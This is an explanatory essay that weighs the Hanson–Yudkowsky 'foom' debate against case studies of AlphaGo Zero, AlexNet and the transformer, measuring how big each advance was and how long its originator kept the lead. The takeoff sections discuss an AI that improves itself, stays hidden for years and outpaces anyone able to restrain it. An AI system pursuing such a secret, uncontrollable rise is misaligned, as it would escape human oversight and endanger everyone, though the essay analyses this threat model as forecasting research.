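# Were the major deep-learning breakthroughs lumpy or quickly replicated?

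## The argument about lumpy innovation and how to test it

Innovation is *lumpy* when a few large advances, rather than many small ones, provide most of the value. This matters for artificial intelligence because of the fear that one team might find a very large advance, keep it to itself, and build systems so far ahead that nobody else could compete with them or restrain them. Writers on AI risk call such a rapid rise, confined to one system or project, a *local takeoff* or "foom". If most advances are small, or if rivals copy the large ones within months, many groups progress together, and governing AI looks more like governing an industry.

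Lumpiness also affects how much warning the world gets. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who has long doubted local takeoff, illustrated this in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts. Suppose powerful AI is two centuries away on average. If it comes from one discovery that could happen at any time, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year, and nobody sees it coming. If it takes a long series of small discoveries, the date varies much less around the average, and onlookers can see it getting closer.

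### Hanson's argument, premise by premise

Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements, with a larger one now and then. In the interview, he gave the example of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. Speed and energy efficiency sometimes jumped, but the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total rise. He grants exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He says even great ideas tend to arrive gradually because a fundamental insight usually needs many smaller, matching insights before it becomes useful.

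His next premise is that AI is no exception. He based this partly on his nine years as an AI researcher. AI papers often presented a box diagram of the system's *architecture*, its overall design, but the good systems he saw were good because somebody had done a lot of work on the details. He also thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that a mind becomes capable by having a lot of them.

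The step from there to "no team gets far ahead" depends on scope. Writing in 2016, Hanson compared firms with nations. One secret innovation can transform a firm's product, but a nation combines the products of thousands of firms, so no single innovation affects it much, and nations grow far more steadily than firms do. An AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have the scope of a nation. If such a system rests on a hundred equally valuable components and a team doubles the value of one, the whole gains 1 percent. To leap ahead of the world at everything, the team would need better versions of most components at once, while everyone else was improving theirs too and selling them to one another. Hanson therefore expects change to spread across the world, though he thinks growth could become very fast once machines can replace most workers.

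The arithmetic works only if the components are of roughly similar value. If a few of them outweigh all the rest together, averaging fails and one discovery can change the total substantially. Hanson accepts that the sizes of innovations are skewed but denies that they are skewed enough for this to happen. He told AI Impacts that an architecture that improves a system by 10 percent is worth having but changes little, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 would suddenly put whoever finds it that far ahead of everyone else. He said evidence of such large gains would change his mind.

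The argument has a gap, because AI capability could jump suddenly even if every insight is small. *Lumpiness*, an undated entry on the Issa Rice wiki, distinguishes small insights that each make an AI a little better from small insights that do almost nothing until enough of them are in place, when the system improves all at once. The first atomic bomb is an example of the second kind. Years of separate work on physics, metallurgy and explosives produced no nuclear yield until the first test in July 1945, which yielded about 20 kilotons. A fair test of Hanson's claim therefore has to measure what systems can do as well as count the ideas that went into them.

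*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson's response to the engineer Eric Drexler, also distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Drexler was concerned with tasks, meaning how wide a range of work one system does, and he expected advanced AI to take the form of many narrow services from separate firms. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that one system trained as a whole would outperform an assembly of parts. Shah could be right about tasks and Hanson right about innovation, because half a dozen companies could each own a model that does thousands of jobs, with progress still spread among them.

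### Yudkowsky's case for local takeoff

Hanson's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts they exchanged on a shared blog in late 2008.

Yudkowsky's central mechanism is recursion. Human researchers improve their tools with brains that stay much the same, whereas an AI able to improve its own design would use each gain to find the next. He compared this to the difference between collecting interest and reinvesting it. Fixed payments add up linearly (y = mt), while reinvested payments grow exponentially (dy/dt = my). Since technology already grows roughly exponentially without improvements to the human brain, Yudkowsky expected steeper growth once an AI could improve itself. Either its improvements would fail to produce further improvements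 and the process would stall, or the process would accelerate rapidly. He thought it unlikely that returns would diminish at just the rate needed for a smooth rise on a human timescale.

He took the origin of humans as evidence that design matters enormously. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and shares much of its anatomy, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. Hanson instead attributed that civilisation mostly to the culture humans accumulated after they crossed a threshold in their ability to copy one another.

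Recursive self-improvement alone does not explain why the gains would stay within one project, since a whole economy of AIs could improve together. To explain this, Yudkowsky pointed to how little the AI programs of 2008 shared. Developers could obtain data, but nobody bought ready-made learned knowledge and plugged it into a new system, because each program represented the world in its own way. An AI that rewrites its own code doesn't have to translate between designs, so it can improve itself far more easily than it can sell the same improvement to an AI of a different design. This part of the argument depended on competing projects continuing to use incompatible architectures.

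Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team devoted to this feedback loop, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience. Despite this head start, his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because the tools did not alter the minds of the people using them.

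They also argued about speed. Hanson took the scenario to mean growth by more than twenty orders of magnitude, some sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant some years of work up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. He wrote that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that two years of secrecy was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Even in his version, then, the originator has to stay ahead for about as long as the takeoff lasts. A live debate in 2011 changed neither man's mind. In a summary quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson said that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation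 powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within weeks.

### Some terms from machine learning

When the debate took place in 2008, there was almost no modern AI to refer to. The later evidence comes from neural networks, and understanding it requires a few terms.

A *neural network* is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The last layer gives the output, which might be the name of an object in a photograph or the probability of each possible next word.

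Those weights and a few similar numbers are the network's *parameters*. Large language models have many billions of them. Anyone with the parameter file and suitable computers can run the model, so publishing the file gives others the finished product, but not the knowledge of how to make a better one.

*Training* sets a network's parameters, which start at random values. A program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many times. In *reinforcement learning*, the training signal is a reward, such as winning a game, and nobody has to supply the right answer.

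*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. It comes from specialised chips, namely GPUs, which were originally made for graphics, and TPUs, which Google designs for its own use. Followers may be unable to replicate a breakthrough if they cannot afford the compute. Compute can also be used to measure the size of an advance. A new method's *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it.

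A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as photographs to label, with a scoring rule. Groups that share nothing else can use it to compare their systems. It measures performance only on the tasks it contains, and once the best systems score near the maximum, it is no longer useful for comparing them.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

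In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, and the old debate started again. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for brute-force search. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, the original AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human expert games and then from playing itself, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

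AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its single network takes a board position and returns p, a probability for each legal move, and v, an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure looks ahead, concentrating on moves with high p and using v to evaluate the positions they lead to. Because the search looks further ahead than the network can, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training then moves p towards the search's choices and v towards the actual results, which makes the next round of search stronger. After three days of training, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. After forty days it had surpassed all its predecessors.

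In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. On Hanson's view, he argued, centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go were supposed to be the hard part, but DeepMind discarded that knowledge and got a better player. The design was also simpler, with one network where AlphaGo had two, which he took as a case where architecture mattered a great deal. In about two years, computer Go went from never having come close to beating a professional to a level where the contest no longer interested anyone, without the kind of self-improvement he had described in 2008. He also argued that a single laboratory was not supposed to get so far ahead of the market. To the extent that nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, the reason was Google's private chips, a "silo of expertise" at DeepMind, or both.

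Hanson replied at once that computer science had produced simple, general and superhuman tools before, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, not evidence that a small number of them could do everything an economy does. In March 2018 he added that one big gain in AI should not much change the estimated distribution of AI gains, just as one unusually big earthquake should not much change estimates of how big earthquakes generally are. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

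How far that holds depends on what each side had predicted. Suppose an advance this large has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a given period under one theory and a 50 percent chance under its rival, and an observer initially favours the first theory nine to one. One such advance raises the rival's probability from 10 percent to about 36 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to about 74 percent. Hanson is right that it takes the second advance to make the rival more likely, but the first also shifts the odds substantially. It would shift them little only if large advances were about equally likely under both theories. Since neither man had stated a rate in advance, AlphaGo Zero could not settle much between them.

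Hanson also proposed a test using existing citation data. If innovation in machine learning had become unusually lumpy, citations should be spread more unevenly across its papers than across papers in other fields, which all have similar citation distributions. He conceded that the test might miss this lumpiness, because citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the absolute size of its advance.

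Yudkowsky's remark about the lone laboratory was easier to check. A week after DeepMind's announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program with the same design. It came without a strong trained network, so volunteers donated GPU time to train one. Facebook followed in May 2018 with ELF OpenGo, which, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), reached a superhuman level after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs and beat professional players. Google's chips and its own expertise had together given DeepMind a lead of about half a year. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists another program with the AlphaGo Zero design, PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent.

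In February 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* presented KataGo, which kept the basic method but improved the learning process in many separate ways. KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, by an estimate based on how often each program ran its network during self-play. Hanson later said that a gain of 10 to 100 times would impress him, but this one came from many refinements by a follower. Leela Zero and ELF could also run each other's networks, and Leela Zero at times trained on data from ELF's stronger networks. Yudkowsky had allowed in 2008 that AIs with the same architecture might manage such exchanges. Here separate organisations had the same architecture because DeepMind had published it.

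### Size and lead are separate questions

AlphaGo Zero seemed to support one side much more strongly when judged by the size of the advance than by how long DeepMind had it to itself. The word "lumpy" conflates these two measures. Hanson's 2008 list of factors that affect the winner's lead in a technological race treated them separately. *Lumpy design*, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap between the best competitor and the rest, while *info leaks* narrow it by letting competitors copy the best. He thought farming and industry had favoured their pioneers less lopsidedly than the origin of life had, mainly because information leaked more.

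Size and lead can combine in four ways:

| | Others soon have it | The originator keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Small advance** | A farmer finds a better way to sharpen a plough, and the neighbours copy it next season | A drinks company guards a recipe slightly better than its rivals' |
| **Large advance** | Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors in several countries were using them within weeks | The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945; the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949 |

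An advance supports local takeoff only if it is large and the originator keeps it from others. A small advance gives its owner too little of a lead, even if it is well guarded, and a large one that spreads quickly benefits everyone. A team that keeps many small improvements secret also holds a large advance, so the relevant measure is the total it keeps from others. Even a large advance that rivals lack may not be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not gain control of the world. For local takeoff, the advance must also lead to further advances, across a broad range of abilities, faster than rivals catch up.

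Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires more than Hanson's position does, because it needs both large advances and a lasting lead. Hanson could be wrong about the size of advances in AI and still be right that no project gets far ahead, provided that the large advances leak to other projects.

The apparent size of an advance also depends on what performance is plotted against. Hanson told AI Impacts about an analysis, published soon after AlphaGo's victory, in which the program was well above the earlier trend in computer Go when plotted by date but on trend when plotted by the computing resources behind each program. Part of what looked like a sudden discovery was therefore a new willingness to spend, and rivals with money can copy that spending without having the idea first.

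### How to time a lead

A lead ends when another group produces a matching result. Its start date is less obvious, and the choice of date can change the measured length of the lead by a factor of two or more.

One can measure replication time from *internal discovery*, when the originator first had the advance working. This starting point matters most for local takeoff, because a secret project can use an advance before anyone else knows to compete. It is also the hardest to establish, because outsiders depend on what the originator later discloses. A second option is the *public demonstration*, which has a definite date. Rivals learn from it that the advance is possible, which is often the most valuable single piece of information they get. The third is the *published method*, which shows how long rivals take to build something once they know how it is done. If a company launches a product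 but never publishes how it works, outsiders can count only from the public demonstration.

DeepMind demonstrated AlphaGo Zero and published its method in October 2017, and ELF OpenGo followed a little under seven months later. But *Nature* had received DeepMind's paper on 7 April 2017, so DeepMind had the advance at least six months before announcing it. Counted from that date, the lead was about thirteen months. Below, "lead" alone means the time from public demonstration to the first matching result by another group, and "internal lead" means the time a laboratory has an advance before demonstrating it.

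How much a lead of a given number of months matters also depends on how fast the field is moving. If capability by some measure doubles every T months, a group that is L months ahead is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). A six-month lead is a factor of 2 when doubling takes six months and a factor of 8 when it takes two. If the whole field speeds up, the gap in capability can widen even while followers stay the same number of months behind.

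The end of the interval depends on whether one counts *replication* or *matching*. Replication means rebuilding the same method and getting about the same results, while a follower matches an advance by reaching the same level of capability in any way, including by distilling the originator's own system. Pascutto's code of October 2017 did neither, because it implemented the method but had not yet reached the same strength. Local takeoff depends on a capability gap, which matching closes, whereas replication is evidence about whether the originator still has a secret. A lead can look shorter than it was if a follower matches on one benchmark but remains well behind on work that the benchmark leaves out. It can also look too long if nobody tries to close it. Few organisations had a reason to use 2,000 GPUs on a board game, and some of DeepMind's half-year lead may reflect that more than any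 difficulty.

Five advances since 2012 have dates and results good enough for this kind of timing: the image classifier AlexNet; the transformer, a network design; the language model GPT-3; chat assistants trained on human feedback; and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1. These advances are famous because they were large, so they cannot show how common large advances are, which is the part of Hanson's claim that depends on the whole distribution. They are better evidence of how long an originator keeps a large advance before others match it.

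## AlexNet, 2012 to 2014

AlexNet is a neural network that identifies the main object in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. In October 2012 they used it to win the annual ImageNet contest by nearly twice the margin of either previous winner. Within a year or two, most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

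### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began it in 2006 and hired online workers to label the pictures. From 2010 she and her colleagues ran a yearly contest on part of the collection. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 contest, the programs then had to label 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

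A program could make five guesses per photograph, because a picture of a dog on a sofa might carry only the label "sofa". Its *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 percent. In the organisers' history of the contest, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, list these results for entries that used only the supplied training data:

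| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Amsterdam | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Singapore | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | Oxford | 7.3% |

The first two winners relied on hand-designed features. Programmers decided in advance what to measure in each small patch of a picture, such as the directions of its edges, and combined the measurements into one long list of numbers. Only the final step, a fairly simple classifier, learned from the labels.

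### How AlexNet worked

Every stage of AlexNet learned from the labels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. The network takes in raw pixel colours and gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

The first five layers are *convolutional*. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each position matches each filter. A filter has the same weights at every position, so one that detects vertical edges can find them anywhere in the image, and the layer needs few parameters. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which learned to detect edges and blobs of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns. The last three layers are *fully connected*, meaning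 that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. These three layers hold almost all of the parameters.

Each unit applies a simple function to its summed input x. Earlier networks mostly used functions such as tanh(x), which flatten when x is large. Adjusting the weights then hardly changes the output, so training is slow. AlexNet used the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps rising for all positive inputs. A small four-layer network reached the same training error six times as fast with ReLUs as with tanh units.

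With 50 parameters for every training photograph, the network could have memorised the answers without learning anything general. The team used two main methods to prevent this. *Dropout* switches off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. *Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of each photograph, here random crops, mirror images and slight colour changes. The crops and mirror images alone made the training set 2,048 times as large, although many of the copies were nearly identical.

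Krizhevsky also wrote fast code for running convolutions on GPUs. He split the network across two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, because it was too big for one card. Training took five to six days. According to Hansen Hsu's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), published by the Computer History Museum, the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

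### Old parts and new ones

Much of what AlexNet used already existed. Several groups had worked out how to train multilayer networks by the 1980s, and Yann LeCun used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, trained a convolutional network called DanNet on GPUs. They won four image-recognition contests with it, though on much smaller datasets than AlexNet's. The Toronto team acknowledged that their two-GPU layout resembled an earlier design of Cireşan's. ReLUs also predated AlexNet by at least two years.

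Dropout, which Hinton's own group introduced that summer, was new, and so was Krizhevsky's code for spreading a network over several GPUs. But the main novelty was training such a large network on so many images, which became possible only after Li's team completed ImageNet in 2009. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called her dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

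Their measurements show roughly how much each technique contributed. Using two GPUs, which made room for more filters, cut top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Normalising the units' outputs cut it by another 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered the error from 18.2 to 16.4 percent. If these gains add up, a single network without the first three changes would have had an error of about 21 percent, still five points better than the runner-up.

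So nearly half of the winning margin came from small refinements, which Hanson thinks provide most progress. The rest came from getting a large convolutional network to work on ordinary photographs at all, which took data, GPUs, ReLUs and dropout together. This resembles the atomic bomb example in the earlier discussion of small insights. Neural networks had failed to beat other methods consistently for more than twenty years, then won by a wide margin once enough of the necessary components were combined.

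### The size of the jump

In ImageNet's official 2012 results, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent using only the supplied training data. A second version, which added two networks first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, reduced the error rate to 15.3 percent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. AlexNet made 37 percent fewer errors than the runner-up, or 41 percent fewer with the extra data. The gap was far too large to be chance, and in ImageNet's analysis AlexNet did better than the Tokyo entry on nearly all categories.

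AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares the jump with the pace of earlier progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. The next year, AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points. That was about four years of progress at the earlier rate, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend.

How far ahead AlexNet was depends on the scale used to measure error, because mistakes become harder to remove as they get rarer. Going from 50 percent error to 49 is much easier than going from 2 percent to 1. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error counts equally, AlexNet was four years ahead. On the scale of 1/error, which is the average number of photographs per mistake, it was six years ahead. None of these figures reaches the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts applied.

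All three estimates rest on a trend drawn through two points. On the plain percentage scale, the jump would be more than six years if the 2011 winner had scored one point worse, and about a year and a half if it had scored one point better. An error of that size is quite possible, since the organisers changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012. The Tokyo entry of 2012 was slightly worse than the Xerox entry of 2011, so without AlexNet there would have been no progress that year.

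Two comparisons on unchanged data are more reliable. The Toronto team tested their network on the 2010 photographs, where the contest winner had an error rate of 28.2 percent and the best method published since had 25.7. AlexNet's was 17.0, so the change of categories did not cause the jump. The 2013 contest reused the 2012 data, and its best entry without a neural network, from the National University of Singapore, had an error rate of 22.4 percent. The old approach had improved by 3.8 points in a year and was still 6 points behind AlexNet. At that pace it would have caught up in the middle of 2015, nearly three years later. This estimate is rough, because by then most of the field had stopped working on the old approach.

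Progress also sped up after AlexNet. The winning error rate fell by 43 percent between 2013 and 2014, compared with AlexNet's 36 percent improvement on the 2011 winner. The top 2014 teams used deeper and better-designed convolutional networks, and several of them independently achieved most of the improvement. A figure of three to six years leaves out this later gain, which followers produced and shared.

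### How long the lead lasted

The Toronto team presented AlexNet at the contest workshop in Florence on 12 October 2012. The next results came out in November 2013. The scores are directly comparable because ImageNet (2013) used the same classification data.

Only one of the six classification teams in the 2012 ImageNet competition used a convolutional network. The next year, sixteen of the eighteen teams listed in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* did. Nine teams beat AlexNet's 2012 top-5 error rate of 16.4 percent. Eight of them also beat the 15.3 percent that AlexNet had reached with extra training data, without using that data themselves.

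A few of these results were close to AlexNet's. Adobe and Oxford both scored 15.2 percent, practically level with AlexNet's better score, and a team with members from Microsoft Research beat its other score, 16.4 percent, by only a third of a point. Three of the nine teams, centred on New York University, also shared members. Counting those three as one, four unconnected groups still clearly beat every Toronto entry: the New York teams, Singapore, Amsterdam and Andrew Howard, a consultant who worked alone.

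AlexNet's lead therefore lasted at most thirteen months, and an annual contest cannot show whether a rival caught up sooner. The internal lead was probably a matter of months. Krizhevsky started training on ImageNet in 2011 and, by Hsu's account, adjusted and retrained the network for about a year before it outperformed its competitors.

Some laboratories roughly halved their error rates by switching from hand-designed features to convolutional networks. Amsterdam's fell from 29.6 to 14.3 percent, and Oxford's from 27.0 to 15.2 percent. Amsterdam also entered a version that ran on an iPhone 5s at two pictures a second, with an error rate of 16.6 percent. A University of Tokyo group that included members of the 2012 runner-up team kept using hand-designed features and had an error rate of 24.4 percent.

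Yangqing Jia, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, entered a program called decaf to replicate AlexNet rather than to win. They followed the published design and training procedure but left out the colour changes. Their single network scored 19.2 percent, against 18.2 for a single AlexNet, and they attributed the difference to the missing step. They published their code and promised to release the trained parameters, so that other researchers could use the network without training one themselves. By 2014, several contestants were building on Caffe, Jia's next software package.

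Teams that copied the method did not always score well. Seven of the sixteen teams with convolutional networks, including decaf, had error rates above 16.4 percent. Two linked teams from Orange Labs and a Beijing university had 25.2 percent, and one from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security had 26.2 percent, the same as the previous year's runner-up. A variant from Saint Petersburg State University did no better than random guessing. This fits Hanson's experience that good AI systems depend on a lot of work on the details, but enough teams got the details right to end AlexNet's lead.

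### Why copying was easy

The Toronto team published nearly everything a rival needed. Their paper gave the size of every layer, the learning rate and the length of training, and a footnote linked to Krizhevsky's GPU code, cuda-convnet. The Singapore team thanked "Alex" for sharing the core code of one of their networks, and the Ministry of Public Security's team also built on cuda-convnet. Anyone who registered for the contest could download the photographs.

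Hardware wasn't an obstacle either. Clarifai, which won in 2013, trained each of its networks for ten days on a single GPU. A university group or a consultant working alone could afford that.

The original AlexNet program stayed private until March 2025, so rivals worked from the paper and the GPU library, which the team had released. The Computer History Museum published the program after five years of negotiation with Google, which by then owned the rights. Hsu notes that many of the programs called "AlexNet" online are reconstructions from the paper.

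### The sale of DNNresearch

The three researchers' expertise was harder to copy, and companies bid heavily for it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join it. Hinton declined and organised an auction among Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and Baidu. DeepMind, then a small start-up, soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu were still bidding when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

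Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had set up in 2012. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the deal on 12 March. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the company and the university. In *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013), Hinton told The Varsity, a student newspaper, that they could still publish "whenever and whatever we like". Google also had computing power to offer. Peter Norvig, one of its research leaders, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

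The purchase did not give Google a lasting lead in image recognition. Eight months after the announcement, nine other teams had beaten AlexNet's 16.4 percent. Google won the 2014 ImageNet contest, but Oxford was less than one point behind, and Microsoft and Andrew Howard were about a point and a half behind. Google's winning team included none of the three Toronto researchers, but it did include two people recruited from groups that had followed them. Jia had rebuilt AlexNet at Berkeley, and Pierre Sermanet had beaten it with the New York University team.

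AlexNet was a large advance, probably worth about three years of progress under the old methods, and its originators led for thirteen months at most. It spread mainly through the paper and the shared code, and less through hiring. But the Toronto team wanted other researchers to adopt its method, so the case is weak evidence about how long a group could keep a comparable advance to itself if it tried.

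## The transformer, 2017 to 2019

The transformer is a neural-network design for text and other sequences. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017 as a method for translating between languages, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. In its first tests, it scored about two points higher than earlier systems on a 100-point scale. Experiments published eight years later suggest the advance was much larger, because the compute the transformer saves seems to grow with the size of the model.

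### Recurrent networks and attention

In the mid-2010s, translation programs usually used *recurrent neural networks*, which processed a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updated its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarised the sentence so far. One network, the encoder, read the source sentence. A second, the decoder, started from the encoder's final state and wrote the translation, often of a different length, word by word.

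Each new word partly overwrites the state, so details from early in a long sentence tend to get lost. The *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has learned gates that control what to keep and discard. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added *attention*, which gives the decoder a weighted average of all the encoder's states, with new weights for every word it writes. While writing the French for "river", the decoder can give most of the weight to the state at "river".

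The underlying network was still recurrent, which made training slow. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, each state depends on the one before it, so a computer has to calculate them one after another. GPUs are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity unused.

Facebook's AI laboratory was working on the same problem. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) presented a translation model made of convolutional layers, the kind AlexNet used for pictures. These layers can process every position in a sentence at once, but each filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so connecting distant words takes several layers.

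### How the transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the attention mechanism. Its design uses *self-attention*, which compares the words of a sentence directly with one another. Uszkoreit, one of the eight inventors, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in *Transformer* (2017), a post on Google's research blog. A recurrent network has to carry "bank" through the words in between before it reaches "river", while self-attention compares the two in one step.

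For each word, a self-attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words to decide how much each should count, then averages their values accordingly:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of words, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the query and key and adding the products. Softmax replaces each score x with e^x and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

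In an example with three words and d = 4, the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "bank", (1, −1, 0, 0) for "crossing" and (1, 1, 1, 1) for "river". The scores are 2, 0 and 4. Dividing by √4 gives 1, 0 and 2, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The values are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 2), where the first number stands for money and the second for water. The new representation of "bank" is 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2), or about (0.24, 1.58), so "river" has moved it towards water. In a real network, training sets all these numbers, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

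Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. Without it, softmax would tend to put nearly all the weight on one word, and training would slow down. Each layer runs eight of these calculations in parallel, which lets it represent different relations between words, and then passes each word through a small ordinary network. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers. Self-attention by itself does not account for word order, so the program adds numbers that encode each word's position.

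Because no state passes from word to word, a GPU can process a whole sentence at once. During training, this is true even of the decoder. The correct translation is already available, so the decoder can predict all its words together, with a mask that hides the later words from each prediction. When it translates something new, it has to generate one word at a time. However, self-attention compares every pair of words, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the computation. With sentences of 50 words and representations of 512 numbers, self-attention still takes only about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer.

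Many of the transformer's parts predated it. Facebook's translator already encoded word positions and had attention in every decoder layer, and Hinton's group had introduced dropout. In Google's tests, removing dropout lowered the translation score by 1.2 BLEU points, about half the transformer's margin over the best earlier single model.

### A gain of about two points

Translation researchers use the BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Vaswani and colleagues compared these systems on two standard tests:

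| System | English–German | English–French | Compute for English–German (10^18 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, LSTMs with attention | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 |
| Facebook, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 |
| Google, LSTMs with "mixture of experts" layers | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 |
| Facebook, several convolutional models combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 |
| Google, base transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Google, big transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

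On English–German, the big transformer beat the best single model by 2.4 points and Facebook's combined models by 2.0. The English–French result is less clear, because "Attention Is All You Need" gives 41.8 in its table and 41.0 in its text. Gehring and colleagues reached 41.6, between those two figures, by combining ten models. The saving in compute was clearer, since the base transformer outscored every earlier English–German system with about one twenty-third of the compute that Facebook's combined models had used.

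Ten months later, another Google team almost closed the gap in quality. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) suspected that part of the transformer's success came from training techniques that would help any design. They added several of these to an LSTM translator, including normalisation of each layer's outputs and several parallel attention calculations. The LSTM scored 28.5 on English–German and 41.0 on English–French, against 27.9 and 40.7 for their own big transformer. The team included two of the transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar.

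In translation, the transformer needed about as many arithmetic operations (FLOP) as the LSTM, but it used the hardware better. On English–French, both models trained for about five days, the LSTM on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16. A reader of the literature in spring 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the transformer was a convenient design with a modest advantage.

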